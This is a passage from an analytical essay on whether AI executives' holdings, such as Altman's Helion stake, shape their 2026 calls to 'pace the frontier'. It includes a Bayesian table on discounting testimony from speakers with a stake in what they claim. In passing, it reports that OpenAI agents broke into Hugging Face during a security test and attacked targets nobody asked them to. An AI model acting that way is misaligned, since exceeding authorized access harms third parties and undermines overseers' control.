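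The timing of Musk's signature looks bad, but the letter was not his first warning. He had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014 and helped found OpenAI because he was worried about Google, so he would probably have signed in any case. More than a thousand other people signed at the outset, many of them academics with no AI lab to protect, and Musk's motives have no bearing on whether the signatories were right.

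Other lab leaders also took the position that suited them. Altman, whose lab had the leading model, complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Amodei, whose company was two years old and trying to catch up, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument may well be correct, but all three answers could have been guessed from where each man's lab stood in the race, without knowing his opinions or outside holdings.

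### The turn towards slowing down in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several executives whose wealth depended on AI publicly asked for it to slow down. That period is the best available test of whether executives' holdings match what they say about pace and risk.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Fortune (2026). The statement asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In early September, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing. Days later, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to The News International's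 *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei published his essay, and within nine hours the leaders of three rival labs had endorsed it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Musk as writing "Dario is right" and Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Berkowitz adds that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. This can only refer to recent calls, because Musk signed one in 2023.

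All of them attached conditions or left room for some. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He proposed giving outside evaluators an employee's access to each lab, then setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman promised evaluators the same access. Two days later he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress or an exemption from competition law. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had begun writing "explicit safety cases" before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle,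 2026) reports that Altman conceded the shift would have a cost but said it would be worth it.

These statements count against the idea that outside holdings control what Altman says. His Helion stake almost tripled in value in June, which should have made him less cautious, but three months later he became more cautious. Hassabis, Musk and Amodei said nearly the same thing on the same day, and Hassabis and Amodei have no publicly known energy holdings. Altman has also made statements before that could hurt his own investments. He called data centres in space "ridiculous" while his family had money in a rocket company that might have launched them, and in August 2025 he told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI.

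A short delay in AI development would barely affect Helion, whose value depends on the industry's eventual size, and Altman has not asked for a smaller industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also described continuing to build smarter AI as imperative. An investor in Helion could endorse both positions. It is also possible that Altman supports a modest slowdown to head off a ban that would ruin his investments. But if his holdings could explain support for speeding up and slowing down equally well, they tell us very little about why he supports either.

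The labs' needs fit the timing better. Congressional elections were less than two months away, data centres were unpopular, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Albergotti (2026) gave a commercial reason in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, writing that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be a good sales pitch. David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government. Otherwise, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning companies using rules to shut out competitors.

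However, the executives could also have honestly changed their minds because of that summer's events. Amodei said he changed his because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and because the agents at OpenAI had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. Executives at four labs saw the same evidence at the same time, so if it frightened them, they would have spoken out together, just as they would have if they had all been worried about Congress.

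### Whether slowing down costs the speaker anything

People usually trust a statement more when it goes against the speaker's interests. Whether a slowdown hurts a lab depends heavily on whether its competitors slow down too. A lab that stops alone loses customers, but if its competitors also stop, it keeps its position and saves money. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

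Four subscribers to the labs' chatbots made a similar observation in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September. They allege that the leaders' endorsements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors that would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) notes in an Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that the plaintiffs do not object to any company deciding on its own to slow down. Amodei had raised the competition problem himself and asked the government for a narrow waiver, which would be unusual for someone forming a secret cartel. The suit does not concern outside holdings, but if the plaintiffs' theory is correct, the executives were asking for something that might be profitable.

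A lab's actions on its own are therefore better evidence of sincerity than its proposals for everyone. OpenAI paused training for two weeks that August to strengthen its safeguards, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

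Critics who want a halt rather than a slowdown were unimpressed by this. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes the essay but objects to Amodei's view that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable". In the passage Lifland objects to, Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

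*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on news of the announcement. That is a gain of roughly $7.30 a share, or more than $1.7 billion on the 240.6 million shares listed under Amodei's name, most of which he has pledged to give away. Investors may have welcomed the lower spending, the lower risk, or something else. Listeners therefore can't assume that an executive who asks for a slowdown is speaking against his own interest.

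Warnings can also serve a company in other ways. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the rules Amodei wants would burden makers of open models, which anyone can download, and so protect Anthropic from cheap competition. Amodei has replied to such charges that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", as Fortune reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Readers can check that reply by looking at which companies each proposal covers. Whether Altman's warnings serve his financial interests depends on the kind of warning, since he gains through World if people worry about fake accounts.

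### How far to discount a statement

Critics of the labs care most about executives' reassurances. In September 2026 Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI "will not put the world in harm's way". Outsiders can't see the company's unreleased models, so they have to take much of that on trust, and critics argue that they should trust a speaker less when he has an interest he hasn't mentioned. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the point with an imaginary oil company that promises to act on climate change later. Even if its managers are trying to be honest, their bottom line might lead them to keep waiting for a final proof that never comes.

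Altman's large investment in Helion suggests that he sincerely believes in abundant energy, which is a fair reply to anyone who calls him a liar. But he could be sincere and still biased, and the experiments on advisers and negotiators suggest that this combination is common. The shares would give him the same reason to talk up demand for power today even if he had inherited them.

Others reply that an argument should be judged on its merits, and for arguments that is right. Lovely could criticize the reasoning about compute overhang without knowing what Altman owned, and a reader can judge that criticism the same way. But executives also give testimony, asking listeners to accept claims such as "Our next models will need ten times the power" because the speaker is well placed to know. The value of such testimony depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give it if it were false,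 and the speaker's holdings can affect that likelihood.

A calculation shows how much difference the holdings can make. Its figures are invented unless they come from a named experiment or a reported holding. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will need a new source of electricity. An expert with no financial stake would claim that it will 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A speaker with a stake sometimes makes the claim whether or not it is true, and otherwise behaves like the expert.

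| How often the speaker would make the claim regardless | Chance of hearing it if true | Chance of hearing it if false | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% of the time | 82% | 28% | 75% |
| 50% of the time | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% of the time | 96% | 84% | 53% |

When a biased speaker makes the claim, the listener's belief never falls below the 50% they started with. The bias means the claim deserves less weight, but it doesn't make the claim evidence for the opposite. It is therefore a mistake to treat a conflict of interest as a refutation. If the speaker denies the claim despite having a reason to make it, the listener's belief drops to 20% in every row, the same as after a denial by the disinterested expert.

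Choosing the row is the difficult step. One option is to set the fraction equal to the share of the speaker's wealth that depends on the claim. With Helion valued at its June 2026 price, Forbes's estimate of Altman's fortune would come to about $7 billion, about two-thirds of it in Helion. A fraction of two-thirds would leave the listener 56% confident after hearing him say that AI needs new power sources. His Cerebras shares are well under 1% of his wealth, so under this rule they call for almost no discount on his praise for its chips, although OpenAI's much larger interest in Cerebras would call for one.

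That rule is surely too harsh. Nearly all of Amodei's wealth is in Anthropic, so the rule would give no weight to anything he said in the company's favour. In the study by Moore and colleagues, auditors working for the company approved 29% of accounts and the others approved 21%, as if the company's auditors approved about 10% regardless of merit. At that rate the listener would end up 75% confident. The auditors had far less at stake than Altman does, so the right level of confidence in what he says about electricity is probably between 56% and 75%. A listener who had never heard of Helion would be 80% confident, and the difference shows roughly how much leaving out the stake inflates the audience's confidence.

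When a second executive makes the same claim, it adds less evidence than it seems to. Anthropic's leaders aren't known to own energy shares, so that concern doesn't apply to its estimate of 50 gigawatts, but Anthropic also wants cheap power. Because Altman, Brockman and Anthropic share that interest, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts. A single forecast from someone who neither builds data centres nor sells them electricity could be better evidence than all of theirs.
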